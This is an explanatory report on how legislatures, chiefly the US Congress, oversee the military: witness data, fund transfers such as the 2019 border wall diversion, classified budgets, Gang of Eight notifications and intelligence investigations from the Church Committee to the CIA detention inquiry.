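If members learn much of what they know from witnesses, it matters who the witnesses are. Jessica Blankshain, Theo Milonopoulos and Derek Reveron of the Naval War College counted more than 6,500 appearances before the House Armed Services Committee for *Called to Testify* (2025). Their data run from 1975 to 2016 but leave out 1977–84, 1987–94 and 1997–2000. Each appearance at a hearing counts once, so a general who testified five times counts five times. A selection of the results:

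| Years | Appearances | Government civilians | Military | Outside the federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | 655 | 24% | 55% | 20% |
| 1985–86 | 833 | 35% | 31% | 34% |
| 1995–96 | 598 | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| 2003–04 | 596 | 33% | 47% | 19% |
| 2013–14 | 504 | 42% | 37% | 21% |
| 2015–16 | 520 | 38% | 38% | 23% |

The study emphasizes that the mix of witnesses was stable, which fits the years after 2006 better than the whole period. The military share rose in the early years of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, then fell back. The shares do not follow party politics in any obvious way. Democratic and Republican chairs called officers about equally often. If members were using generals to embarrass the White House, one would expect the committee to have called more officers when the president's opponents controlled the House, but it did not.

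The slowly growing civilian share of witnesses is less clearly a good sign for civilian control than Blankshain and colleagues suggest, because their "government civilians" include GAO auditors, congressional researchers and even members of Congress. These legislative-branch witnesses rose from 3 percent of government civilians in 2007–08 to 23 percent in 2013–14. Over the same years, the Pentagon's civilians slipped from about 25 to 24 percent of all witnesses, and in 2013–14 officers still outnumbered them by roughly three to two. The committee was hearing more from the legislative branch, which helps it check the Pentagon's claims, but it was not turning to the Pentagon's civilians any more than before.

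The mix of officers who testified also changed. Combatant commanders made no appearances in 1975–76, four in 1985–86, 27 in 2009–10 and 14 in 2015–16. The Goldwater–Nichols Act had raised their standing, and wars kept them in demand. *Called to Testify* suggests that hearing more from commanders could tilt Congress toward immediate needs, since they plan about three years ahead and service chiefs about twenty.

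A head count cannot show what members asked, whether witnesses answered candidly or whether anyone changed a vote. It also misses classified briefings, staff visits and private conversations, which may matter more. General Wesley Clark, for example, made a practice of meeting every congressional delegation that came to his region when he was a commander in Europe. The study covers only the House, so the results could differ for the Senate committee, which confirms officers.

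The study describes a hearing that better shows what testimony can do. In September 2021 the House committee questioned Austin, General Mark Milley and General Kenneth McKenzie about the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Adam Smith, the Democratic chairman, had called the hearing even though the president was also a Democrat. Smith warned colleagues against asking the generals whether they had disagreed with President Biden, because commanders cannot advise a president frankly if they must later repeat the advice in public. Mike Rogers, the senior Republican, asked anyway. Both generals said they had favored keeping about 2,500 troops and that the president had listened to them.

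Smith and Rogers each had a point. Rogers was asking for something the committee is entitled to, because officers promise the Senate at confirmation that they will give Congress their honest professional opinion. But a president who expects officers to share their views with Congress may stop inviting unwelcome advice, which would leave less for Congress to discover. Mark Esper, a former defense secretary, proposed that combatant commanders should usually testify only alongside civilians from the secretary's office. Committees could then put policy questions to the people who make policy, but the secretary's staff could also hear what officers tell Congress.

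### Why most legislatures do less

Few other legislatures could hold that hearing. Saideman and colleagues compared fifteen democracies and found that only Germany's legislature matched Congress. Many defense committees have no access to classified information and only a few staff. Members of Chile's Congress told the researchers that they were still trying to find out how much the military spent, not trying to change it.

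The three researchers found that oversight varied widely among presidential systems and among British-style parliaments, though they had expected the form of government to explain the differences. They now point to the number and focus of the committees, and to how far the executive controls them.

The United States has at least six committees that oversee defense in some form. Several other democracies have a single committee for both defense and foreign affairs, where defense can become an afterthought. But the combined committees of the French and Australian senates do more oversight than the dedicated defense committee in Canada's House of Commons. Sweden gives some of the work to a defense commission outside parliament.

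Executive control of the legislature seems to explain more about how well oversight works. Party discipline usually suppresses oversight in Canada and New Zealand. Britain has a similar constitution but more independent backbenchers, and Australian governments usually lack a majority in the upper house, so committees in both countries can challenge the government. In Brazil and Chile, the president dominates the legislature. Coalition governments in Belgium, Finland and Norway fall in between, because a party that does not hold the defense ministry wants to learn about scandals there but does not want them to bring down its own government.

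This account is plausible, but it rests on interviews in fifteen countries, and explaining weak oversight by executive control is nearly circular, because a committee that the government can silence is almost by definition a weak overseer. The practical advice is more useful. Legislatures can have a dedicated committee with access to secrets without constitutional change, but loosening party discipline is probably hopeless where members see themselves first as party loyalists.

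Article 45a of Germany's constitution directly limits executive control by allowing the Bundestag's defense committee to turn itself into a committee of inquiry, with power to summon witnesses and obtain files. It must do so if a quarter of its members ask, so the opposition can start an investigation that the governing parties would prefer to avoid. The committee used this power in December 2009, after a German colonel had ordered an air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan that killed many civilians. Press reports had already exposed the matter and forced a former defense minister out of the cabinet. The inquiry heard witnesses and obtained documents, but in 2011 the coalition and the opposition drew opposite conclusions from the evidence.

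### Whether mandates bind an executive that disputes them

The minority party in the US Congress has no such right. Democrats could not issue subpoenas in 2025 and 2026 because Republicans controlled both chambers. The executive branch also skipped some steps that the law already required. Trump dismissed inspectors general without giving the required notice, and the Pentagon cut civilian jobs without first doing the required analysis.

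An official can also obey the words of a mandate while defeating its purpose. The fiscal 2021 act, passed over Trump's veto, required the removal of Confederate names from Army bases, and Fort Bragg became Fort Liberty in 2023. In February 2025 Hegseth restored the name Fort Bragg, but in honor of Roland Bragg, a private in the Second World War who shared the Confederate general's surname. Other bases got their old names back in the same way.

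Democratic presidents have disregarded such provisions too. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners held at Guantánamo Bay for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. GAO concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law and spent money without authority. Nobody went to court over it. In the agency model's terms, the violation was certain to be discovered but very unlikely to be punished.

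The drafts for fiscal 2027 suggest that lawmakers have learned from this. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets both versions as an effort to check the Pentagon after disputes over the war with Iran and the firing of senior officers. The Senate's version includes measures to ensure the Pentagon carries out the purchasing reforms of the 2026 act, and it restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. These measures suggest that Congress does not trust the first law to work by itself. Part of the complaint, though, is that the Pentagon has not used new freedoms Congress gave it, which does not amount to disobedience.

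These measures take effect only when the bill becomes law, and in 2026 it stalled. On July 14 it failed to advance in the Senate on a procedural vote of 50 to 46, because ending debate there normally takes 60 votes. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, called the bill "a referendum on the Iran war", according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Democrats in US Senate block defense bill amid frustrations with Donald Trump* explained that Democrats feared approving a huge military budget would look like approving the war. The House passed its version later that month by only 216 to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. Blocking the bill was one of the few strong moves open to a minority without subpoena power, but it also held up restrictions on the Pentagon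 that many Democrats wanted.

The defense bill was still unfinished on November 7, 2026, when *GOP's lame-duck clock is ticking* (McDaniel and Simon, 2026) listed it among the outgoing Congress's remaining tasks. Finishing in December would not be unusual, but if Congress does not finish the bill before its term ends in early January, the bill dies and the next Congress must start again.

Democrats will control that Congress, having won both chambers in the November elections (Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, 2026). An early count gave them 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats, including two independents (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check*, 2026). They will chair the committees, issue the subpoenas and decide which nominees get a vote. The presumed next chair of the House committee was already talking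 about a $1 trillion cap on defense spending (McDougall, *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, 2026). New mandates will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so the change should increase Congress's access to information more than its power to give orders.

### Partisanship, local spending and micromanagement

Critics of the committees say that members attack the other party's president and protect their own. The 2026 votes support this criticism, and Saideman and colleagues expect polarization to weaken congressional oversight. But rivalry also gives members a reason to investigate. Rogers probably wanted to embarrass Biden, and the public learned something true about the advice Biden had received. The worse problem is that committees can stay silent when one party controls Congress and the presidency, which is why Germany's one-quarter rule is attractive.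 Smith's Afghanistan hearing shows that a chair can investigate a president of the same party, but one hearing cannot show how often chairs do.

The criticism that members use the bill to fund local projects is harder to answer. After the Senate committee approved its 2027 bill, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota celebrated "several wins" for the state, including $43.7 million for National Guard construction (*Rounds cheers committee passage of 2027 NDAA*, Ripon Advance, 2026). A member with a base at home has a good reason to learn about defense and may know more than anyone at the Pentagon about what the base needs repaired, but is a poor judge of whether it should exist. Congress more or less admitted this in 1988, when it let an independent commission choose which bases to close and limited itself to accepting or rejecting the whole list.

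Pentagon officials also complain of micromanagement, and some of the examples are silly, such as members arguing over the camouflage patterns on uniforms. Detailed instructions are easier to defend where officials have ignored or sidestepped general ones, as with the base names. The reports Congress requires are harder to defend, because each one takes staff time to write and the committees do not read them all. Congress would lose little by dropping the reports nobody uses, and members might then more easily notice important details in the rest, such as a line about 645 troops in Niger.

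## Military budgets, transfers between accounts and secret spending

The annual defense authorization act permits programs, but funding them takes a second law, the defense appropriations act, because the Constitution bars officials from drawing money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it. The Pentagon can submit a required report two years late with little consequence, but it cannot buy a destroyer without an appropriation.

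### Purpose, amount and time

An appropriation fixes what officials may spend money on, how much they may spend and how long they have. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft for fiscal 2027, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), gives the Army $56,052,343,000 for active-duty soldiers' pay, clothing, travel and similar costs. Such money normally expires at the end of the fiscal year. Research takes longer, so the House's June draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives the Navy until September 2028 to commit its $34.6 billion for research.

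Two general laws enforce these limits. The Purpose Act requires officials to spend money only on what Congress appropriated it for. The Antideficiency Act forbids them to spend or promise more than an account holds, or to promise money before Congress has provided it. A knowing and willful violation of the Antideficiency Act can bring up to two years in prison, but no one is known to have been prosecuted under it, even after GAO found that the 2014 exchange of Taliban prisoners had violated it.

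Enforcing the limits also requires records that show which account paid for each purchase, and the Pentagon has just failed its ninth yearly audit, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). With weak records and no prosecutions, the main deterrent is the committees' power to give the Pentagon less money, or less freedom to move it, the following year.

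### Moving $40 million from trucks to jammers

Needs change during the year, so Congress lets the Pentagon move some money. Suppose the Army decides in March that it needs $40 million more to develop a device for jamming small drones. It wants to take the money from a $150 million budget line for buying trucks. The jammer has its own $60 million line in a different account, for research. Under the rules for fiscal 2026, the move would go roughly as follows.

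1. Army budget staff check whether the move is allowed at all. In section 8005 of the 2026 appropriations act, the U.S. Congress permitted transfers only for unforeseen military needs of higher priority, and never for an item that Congress had refused to fund. Section 8006 also protects sums that Congress itself added for weapons and research, so the Army cannot take truck money that lawmakers put in.
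2. They check the size. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, a statement explaining the act line by line, limits unapproved moves to $15 million or 20 percent of a weapons or research line, whichever is less. For pay and operations the limit is simply $15 million. If trucks and jammers shared an account, the Army could move $12 million (20 percent of the jammer's line) without asking. The limits are cumulative, so four moves of $10 million would not get around them. Because the jammer's money has to cross from one account to another, the Army must ask whatever the amount.
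3. The Pentagon's comptroller, its chief financial officer, writes a formal request. The secretary must find that the transfer is in the national interest, and the White House budget office must approve it.
4. The request goes to the armed services committees of both chambers and the defense subcommittees of both appropriations committees. By custom the Pentagon waits for all four to agree.
5. The Pentagon moves the money and notifies Congress. The $40 million takes on the rules of its new account, so the Army has two years to commit it instead of the three it usually has for trucks. It also counts toward the annual ceiling on transfers.

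The comptroller has to send Congress a baseline table of every program's funding before any of this can start, except in an emergency.

| Rule in fiscal 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|
| No more than $6 billion in general transfers a year | Law |
| Only for unforeseen needs of higher priority, and never for an item Congress refused | Law |
| No transfers out of sums Congress added for weapons or research | Law |
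| Prompt notice to Congress | Law |
| Limits of $15 million or 20 percent on unapproved moves | Committees' directions to the Pentagon |
| Waiting for the four committees to approve | Custom, which Pentagon regulations also require |

In practice, the most important check is the custom of getting approval from the congressional committees before moving money between accounts. The Department of War's *Execution Flexibilities for the Department of Defense Appropriations* states that the law requires only prompt notice and that prior approval rests on an "understanding" with the committees. Congress could hardly make this custom law, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single chamber cannot veto executive decisions, and a veto by a single committee would surely fail too. The Pentagon usually waits for approval anyway because it will need the same committees' support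 next year.

The Pentagon wants more freedom to move money between accounts. In January 2026, appropriators offered faster decisions on its requests but kept the thresholds for requiring approval, according to Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD’s acquisition reform agenda* (2026). The $6 billion ceiling on transfers is less than 1 percent of the $839.2 billion the act provides. The ceiling was $8 billion in fiscal 2025, and the House draft for 2027 would cut it to $3 billion.

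### The border wall transfers of 2019

In February 2019, after a 35-day government shutdown, Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion of the $5.7 billion he had demanded for barriers on the Mexican border. Trump signed the bill, declared a national emergency the same day and moved to use military funds for more barriers.

| Date | Sum | Legal authority | Main sources of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
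| March and May 2019 | $2.5 billion | General transfer authority, then section 284, which allows fences against drug smuggling | Army pay, aid to Afghan forces, other programs |
| September 2019 | $3.6 billion | Section 2808, which allows emergency military construction | 127 construction projects |
| February 2020 | $3.8 billion | As in March and May 2019 | Aircraft, ships, National Guard equipment |

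The Pentagon did not ask the four committees for approval before it moved the first $1 billion into its counter-drug account. The Democrats who chaired the House Armed Services Committee and the House defense appropriations subcommittee refused consent in writing, but the Pentagon went ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities* found that the transfers to the account met the Pentagon's own criteria for requiring prior approval. The comptroller had filed them as a "reprogramming action", a label that had not appeared on any completed request since at least 1999.

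It was less clear whether the transfers were also illegal. Several states and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, arguing that section 8005 ruled out the transfers because Congress had just denied money for the wall. The administration answered that Congress had never considered, let alone denied, the Department of Homeland Security's specific request to the Pentagon for counter-drug fencing. In September 2019, GAO sided with the administration on the first transfers, but a federal appeals court sided with the plaintiffs in June 2020.

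By then the ruling made little difference to construction, because the Supreme Court had voted five to four in July 2019 to let the spending continue. The Court reasoned that the plaintiffs probably had no right to enforce section 8005. President Biden stopped the work in January 2021, and the Court never decided whether the transfers were lawful.

Congress was no more effective. It voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. The House tried to cut the annual transfer ceiling from $4 billion to $1 billion, but the final law kept it at $4 billion, and it has since risen. The lasting change was a cap in the fiscal 2021 defense bill, which limits emergency construction under section 2808 to $500 million, or $100 million inside the continental United States. The cap rules out a repeat of the $3.6 billion diversion. The other $6.3 billion went through the counter-drug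 account, where the main restraints are still the annual ceiling and the committees' custom. The Pentagon has shown that it can break that custom without losing much.

### Stopgaps and one-time money in 2025 and 2026

When Congress cannot agree on appropriations in time, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly extends the previous year's funding. In fiscal 2025 the US military ran on stopgaps for a full year for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Congress normally sets each program's funding in tables that have the force of law. For 2025, the defense committees instead gave the department these figures in consultations after the stopgap had passed.

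A stopgap funding law usually prevents the Pentagon from starting new programs or speeding up production. Those limits applied again in fiscal 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026) describes a lapse in funding from October 1 to November 12, 2025, followed by a stopgap, a second lapse of a few days, and a full-year act on February 3, 2026.

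The first lapse was a good test of how quickly Congress can stop a military by withholding money. The Pentagon began it with $382.4 billion in unspent appropriations from earlier years, so much of its buying and research could continue, but Congress provides money for pay only one year at a time. In October Trump ordered the Pentagon to pay the troops anyway, and it did so with billions of dollars that Congress had appropriated for research. This is hard to reconcile with the Purpose Act, but few members of Congress wanted to object to paying soldiers.

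Congress's control also loosens when it funds the military through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. In July 2025 Republicans used it to provide $156.2 billion for national defense, nearly all of it for the Pentagon, which can commit the money until the end of fiscal 2029. Pentagon officials who already have money for several years have less reason to satisfy congressional committees in any one year.

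About $23 billion of it was for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield over the United States. In the statement on the 2026 act, appropriators complained that they could not oversee the program properly because the Pentagon had chosen not to give them full budget details, a deployment schedule or a final design. They ordered a spending plan within 60 days, but Congress had provided the money about six months earlier and so had little leverage.

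The arrangement has also caused problems for the Pentagon. It planned its 2026 budget around what it expected the reconciliation law to contain, but its plan and the law differed by $26.6 billion. Breaking Defense's *FY26 defense bill boosts budget by $8B* (2026) described the gap as essentially a list of accounting errors, which left Virginia-class submarines and other programs short of money. Almost a year after the law passed, officials had committed only half of the funds.

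For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for another $350 billion through reconciliation. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November 2026 that this was "not going to happen". The Senate's Republican-led appropriations committee objected most strongly to a request for $43.4 billion to start multiyear missile contracts with one-time money, which it called "at best, a contradiction in terms". Its bill moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into ordinary annual funding. The bill includes $9.4 billion for Golden Dome (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Defense, 2027*), while the administration had wanted $17 billion (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). Party loyalty alone would not predict that senators of the president's own party would defend their committee's control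 of the money.

Presidents also get around Congress by refusing to spend. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 allows them to delay spending for a few reasons or to ask Congress to cancel it. If Congress does not agree to cancel it within 45 days, not counting its longer recesses, they must release the money. In 2019 the White House budget office held back $214 million of Pentagon aid for Ukraine, which GAO concluded was illegal. In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the waiting period ended. The Supreme Court let him keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit over the money continued. As in the border wall case, the majority doubted that the plaintiffs had the right to sue. The same tactic could work on any military account that expires on September 30.

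### The secret part of the budget

Most secret military spending is included in the public totals. For example, the published act might give the Air Force one large sum for research that includes money for a secret aircraft, but the amount for the aircraft appears only in a classified annex. In recent years, the Air Force's published budget has included roughly $40 billion a year that the service passes on to other agencies and does not control.

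The website OpenOMB publishes the White House budget office's releases of money to agencies. Its *Department of Defense Working Capital Funds* lists $52.4 million of reconciliation money for the Air Force in an ordinary account for internal supplies and services. A footnote refers to a classified attachment that breaks down the classified programs within that amount, so outsiders cannot see the breakdown.

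Section 8006 gives the annex the same force of law as the published tables. The defense and intelligence committees and their cleared staff work with it directly. Other members of Congress can usually ask to read it in a secure room, but they cannot discuss it in open debate, so most vote on sums they have not seen. Only named people may know the details of a special access program. Starting or substantially changing one requires 30 days' notice to the defense committees, but notice does not guarantee a useful briefing.

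The US government publishes the total budgets of two intelligence programs. The National Intelligence Program funds the CIA and activities that serve several agencies, such as satellite imagery. The Military Intelligence Program funds intelligence that supports the armed forces' own operations.

| Program | Latest published appropriation | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Program | $73.3 billion (fiscal 2025) | $81.9 billion |
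| Military Intelligence Program | $30.9 billion (fiscal 2026) | $50.0 billion |

The figures for the National Intelligence Program come from two releases by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) and *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The Pentagon's figures for the Military Intelligence Program appear in Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. These figures exclude secret weapons, so they understate total secret spending. The military request for 2027 is 62 percent above the 2026 appropriation, and the Pentagon has published no breakdown that would explain the increase.

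The case for publishing more starts with the Constitution, which requires a regular public account of all public money. A taxpayer tried to enforce that clause against the CIA, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that he had no right to sue. Supporters of disclosure can also point out that publishing the total has done no obvious harm since Congress required it in 2007, although intelligence officials had argued for years that even the total would help foreign governments. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 had recommended publishing both the total and a figure for each agency, but Congress required only the total.

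Officials who oppose further disclosure have a stronger case for keeping the details secret than they had for keeping the total secret. A foreign government could infer from a sudden rise in one line that the United States was building a new kind of satellite, and from several years of such figures roughly when it would be ready. Even agency totals might reveal something about a small agency with one large project. Agency totals would also do little to expose waste, since a citizen who knows what the National Security Agency costs still cannot tell whether any of its programs work.

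Publishing agency totals a year or two late, as the commission's recommendation would allow, looks like a reasonable compromise. Voters could see which agencies were growing, though judging individual programs would still require a clearance.

### Contract approval in the Bundestag

Germany's parliament controls military spending at a later point than Congress does. After the Bundestag passes the budget, the government must still submit each military contract worth more than €25 million to the budget committee before signing it. Germans call these submissions "25-Millionen-Euro-Vorlagen".

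The €25 million threshold has stayed the same during Germany's rearmament and was still in use in November 2026. The government raised other limits for smaller military purchases from August 2025, according to a Bundestag document. Grosswald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026) reported that the committee had decided on 68 submissions that year by November 7, with 38 more planned.

The committee sometimes withholds approval. In April 2026 it paused an order for the German brigade in Lithuania, and the newsletter longform.social (2026) expected the ministry to justify a unit price that had doubled. The same newsletter reported that the committee refused to approve buying fuel containers from a single supplier and required competing bids. American committees rarely make such a direct choice, because they approve a budget line for fuel equipment and leave the contract to the Pentagon. The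 German method also lets the committee catch a bad price before the state owes money, whereas an auditor would find it afterward.

The committee's review takes time, and the pause threatened to delay equipment that the brigade was due to receive by 2027. The number of contracts is also a problem. In December 2025 the committee approved 30 projects worth €50 billion, including €21 billion for soldiers' personal equipment, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Germany*. Members can hardly have examined all 30 closely. A higher threshold would give them more time for the largest contracts, but smaller overpriced orders would then go through without a vote.

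## Small cleared groups that oversee classified programs

Voters cannot judge secret programs and operations, so democracies let a few legislators examine them on everyone else's behalf. Voters then have to trust these legislators, who cannot explain their conclusions to the public.

The political scientist Michael Colaresi describes a "secrecy dilemma" in *Democracy Declassified* (2014). Secrecy helps a state against its rivals, but it also lets officials hide corruption or incompetence from voters. Colaresi argues that overseers with access to secrets can deter some of this abuse and also make secrecy easier to accept, because people may support a policy they cannot inspect if they expect somebody independent to inspect it. On this view, oversight also benefits armies and spy agencies, since the public will let them keep more secrets. But the public cannot easily tell a strict committee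 from one that sees little and approves everything, so a weak committee can reassure people just as well until a scandal breaks.

### Who hears about a secret operation

US law is strictest about covert action, which means attempts to influence events abroad while hiding the American role, for example by arming rebels. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to approve each operation in a written "finding" that it supports identifiable foreign policy aims. Both congressional intelligence committees must normally receive the finding before the operation starts.

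In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may limit access to a finding to the "Gang of Eight": the party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must give these eight written reasons for the restriction and send the other committee members a general description. After 180 days, the president must either open the finding to both committees or send the eight a new statement of reasons. The president can renew the restriction repeatedly, so it could last for years.

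Congress created the Gang of Eight in 1980, after President Carter launched the failed hostage rescue in Iran without telling the intelligence committees. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, wanted at least someone in Congress to know about such operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* describes how the House committee tried in 2009 to take the decision about access away from the president. The White House threatened a veto, and Congress settled for the written reasons and the 180-day rule.

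Under section 119 of the U.S. Code, the 30 days' notice for special access programs goes to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. If the defense secretary decides that including certain details in reports to the committees would harm national security, the secretary can limit those details to each committee's chair and senior minority member. Officials call these programs "waived". The Federation of American Scientists says eight legislators may learn of them, which would match two leaders from each of the four full committees. The law also lists two appropriations subcommittees, whose leaders could bring the total to twelve.

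| Activity | Who hears | When | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees | Before it starts | Cleared committee staff, by practice |
| Especially sensitive covert action | Gang of Eight | Before it starts | Usually none; the law does not mention staff |
| Especially sensitive intelligence gathering | The four intelligence committee leaders, by custom | Varies | In the past, sometimes one or two senior aides |
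| Special access program | Armed services and appropriations committees | 30 days before it starts | Cleared committee staff |
| Waived special access program | Leaders of those committees get the withheld details | 30-day notice still applies | Staff directors, under 2017 rules |

The rule on staff directors comes from a U.S. Air Force (2017) policy, which let the secretary or deputy secretary of defense admit others. An older Department of Defense directive, replaced in 2024, also required all waived material sent to Congress to stay in the Pentagon's custody, so a senator could read a document but not keep it.

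It is less clear whether the committees still receive yearly reports on special access programs. A note in the U.S. Code lists those reports among duties that ended in December 2021, but another part of the code still describes the department as required to report. The note does not affect the 30-day notice.

### Military or intelligence?

Suppose Americans secretly pay truck drivers in a hostile country to cut the power to a radar station on the night of an air strike. If the CIA runs the operation, it is covert action, so the president must sign a finding and tell the intelligence committees in advance. If a military commander runs it in preparation for an openly acknowledged attack, the Pentagon may call it a "traditional military activity", which the covert action law exempts. The armed services committees would then hear about it in a briefing on the whole campaign, quite possibly afterward.

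*Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) describes a long dispute over whether some secret military activities count as covert action. In 1990 the Senate Intelligence Committee said that secretly recruiting foreigners to support a military operation was covert action. The Pentagon calls it "operational preparation of the environment" and treats it as military. The House Intelligence Committee complained in 2009 that the Pentagon used this label wherever some distant, theoretical battle might one day take place, and that the defense committees could not be expected to oversee intelligence work. An operation could therefore escape serious attention from both the intelligence and defense committees. The House committee was still complaining in 2016. A few legislators sit on both an intelligence and a defense committee, which must help, but they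 can only combine the information each committee has been given.

Congress itself has sometimes preferred the category with looser oversight rules. In 2018 it classed secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, partly because the covert action rules had made them hard to approve. The defense committees now receive quarterly briefings on these operations. For raids and strikes against particular people outside a declared war zone, the Pentagon must notify those committees in writing within 48 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023).

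Two commando raids show how much discretion the executive has over when to tell Congress about an operation. American troops killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 in what officials later acknowledged was a covert action, and the Obama administration briefed the Gang of Eight on the events leading up to it. In January 2026 American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Scripps News' *Democrats slam Trump for not notifying Congress before Maduro raid* reported that the administration called the raid a law enforcement operation with military help and told Congress only afterward. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the raid did not allow for advance notice because it depended on a trigger.

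Surprise mattered in the strikes on Iran too, yet Rubio phoned the Gang of Eight the night before the February 2026 attack and reached seven of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026). Before the June 2025 strikes, the administration had told Republicans but not Democrats, PolitiFact noted. Roll Call's *Warner demands intel sharing after secret GOP Venezuela briefing* (2025) covered a similar complaint that October about a Republican-only briefing on the strikes against alleged drug boats. A cleared group drawn only from the president's party can still keep a secret, but its members have little reason to question the president.

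### The Church Committee, 1975–76

For most of the Cold War, no committee had the job of overseeing intelligence. When President Eisenhower had the CIA overthrow Iran's government in 1953, no law required him to tell anyone in Congress. In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed that the CIA had spied on American opponents of the Vietnam War. The Senate responded within weeks by setting up a special committee under Senator Frank Church.

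The Church Committee's staff of about 150 interviewed some 800 people and reviewed about 110,000 documents. The committee found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro, and had opened Americans' mail for two decades. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, had copied millions of private telegrams. The FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King Jr., and Army intelligence had collected files on an estimated 100,000 Americans. President Ford asked the committee not to publish its findings on assassination, but it published them anyway.

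Otis Pike, who led a parallel House investigation, fought the White House over access and secrecy. In January 1976 the House voted not to release his committee's report without the president's approval, but someone leaked it to the press. The two committees nonetheless became the model for permanent ones, which the Senate created in 1976 and the House in 1977. In 1978 Congress also set up a special court to approve wiretaps for intelligence purposes inside the United States.

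The conditions were unusually favorable. A newspaper had already drawn attention to the abuses, the White House was weak after Watergate, and the abuses had happened under presidents of both parties, so neither party could gain much by hiding them. A temporary committee also has no future relationship with the agencies to protect, whereas the permanent committees need the agencies' cooperation every year.

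### Informed but alone: surveillance after 2001

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to monitor certain communications of people in the United States without court approval. The White House told the four leaders of the intelligence committees that month and later told a few others. They could not discuss the program with colleagues or ask their own lawyers whether it was legal.

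After a briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that without staff he could not fully evaluate the program, much less endorse it. He kept a sealed copy in the committee's secure offices. The program continued, and the public learned of it from the *New York Times* in December 2005.

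The restriction may not have been legal. The Gang of Eight rule covers covert action, which by law excludes intelligence gathering. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, argued in 2006 that the full committees should therefore have been told about the program. Telling only four leaders about sensitive intelligence gathering is a custom that the committees have accepted, but no statute provides for it.

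Defenders of restricted briefings reply that the leaders can take their objections to the president or persuade Congress to cut off the money. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year, so the leaders could urge their committees not to refill it. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that this only works if the leaders first tell the committees about the operation. Congress also has no legal power to veto a covert action.

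Secrecy limited oversight even when more legislators were informed. By 2011 the full intelligence committees knew that the NSA was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned in public that people would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted the law, but they could not say why. At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and Wyden knew this was false but could not say so. Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked proof of the collection, and in 2015 Congress ended it.

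### Six million pages on CIA detention

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and interrogated them using methods such as waterboarding, which simulates drowning. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee first heard about these methods in September 2006, hours before President Bush publicly acknowledged the prisons. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate.

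The CIA gave the committee's staff more than six million pages but required them to work in a building it leased, on computers it supplied, with a section of the network reserved for the committee. In 2010 the staff noticed that documents were disappearing and found that the CIA had removed about 900 from the committee's section. They also found an internal CIA review that, according to Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, supported many of their conclusions.

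In January 2014, CIA director John Brennan told Feinstein that the agency had searched the committee's section of the network to find out how the staff had obtained the review. Feinstein said on the Senate floor that the CIA may have violated the constitutional separation of powers. Brennan at first denied that the agency had hacked the Senate, but he apologized after the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files. Nobody was punished. A review board appointed by Brennan recommended no discipline, and the Justice Department declined to open a criminal case against CIA employees or committee staff.

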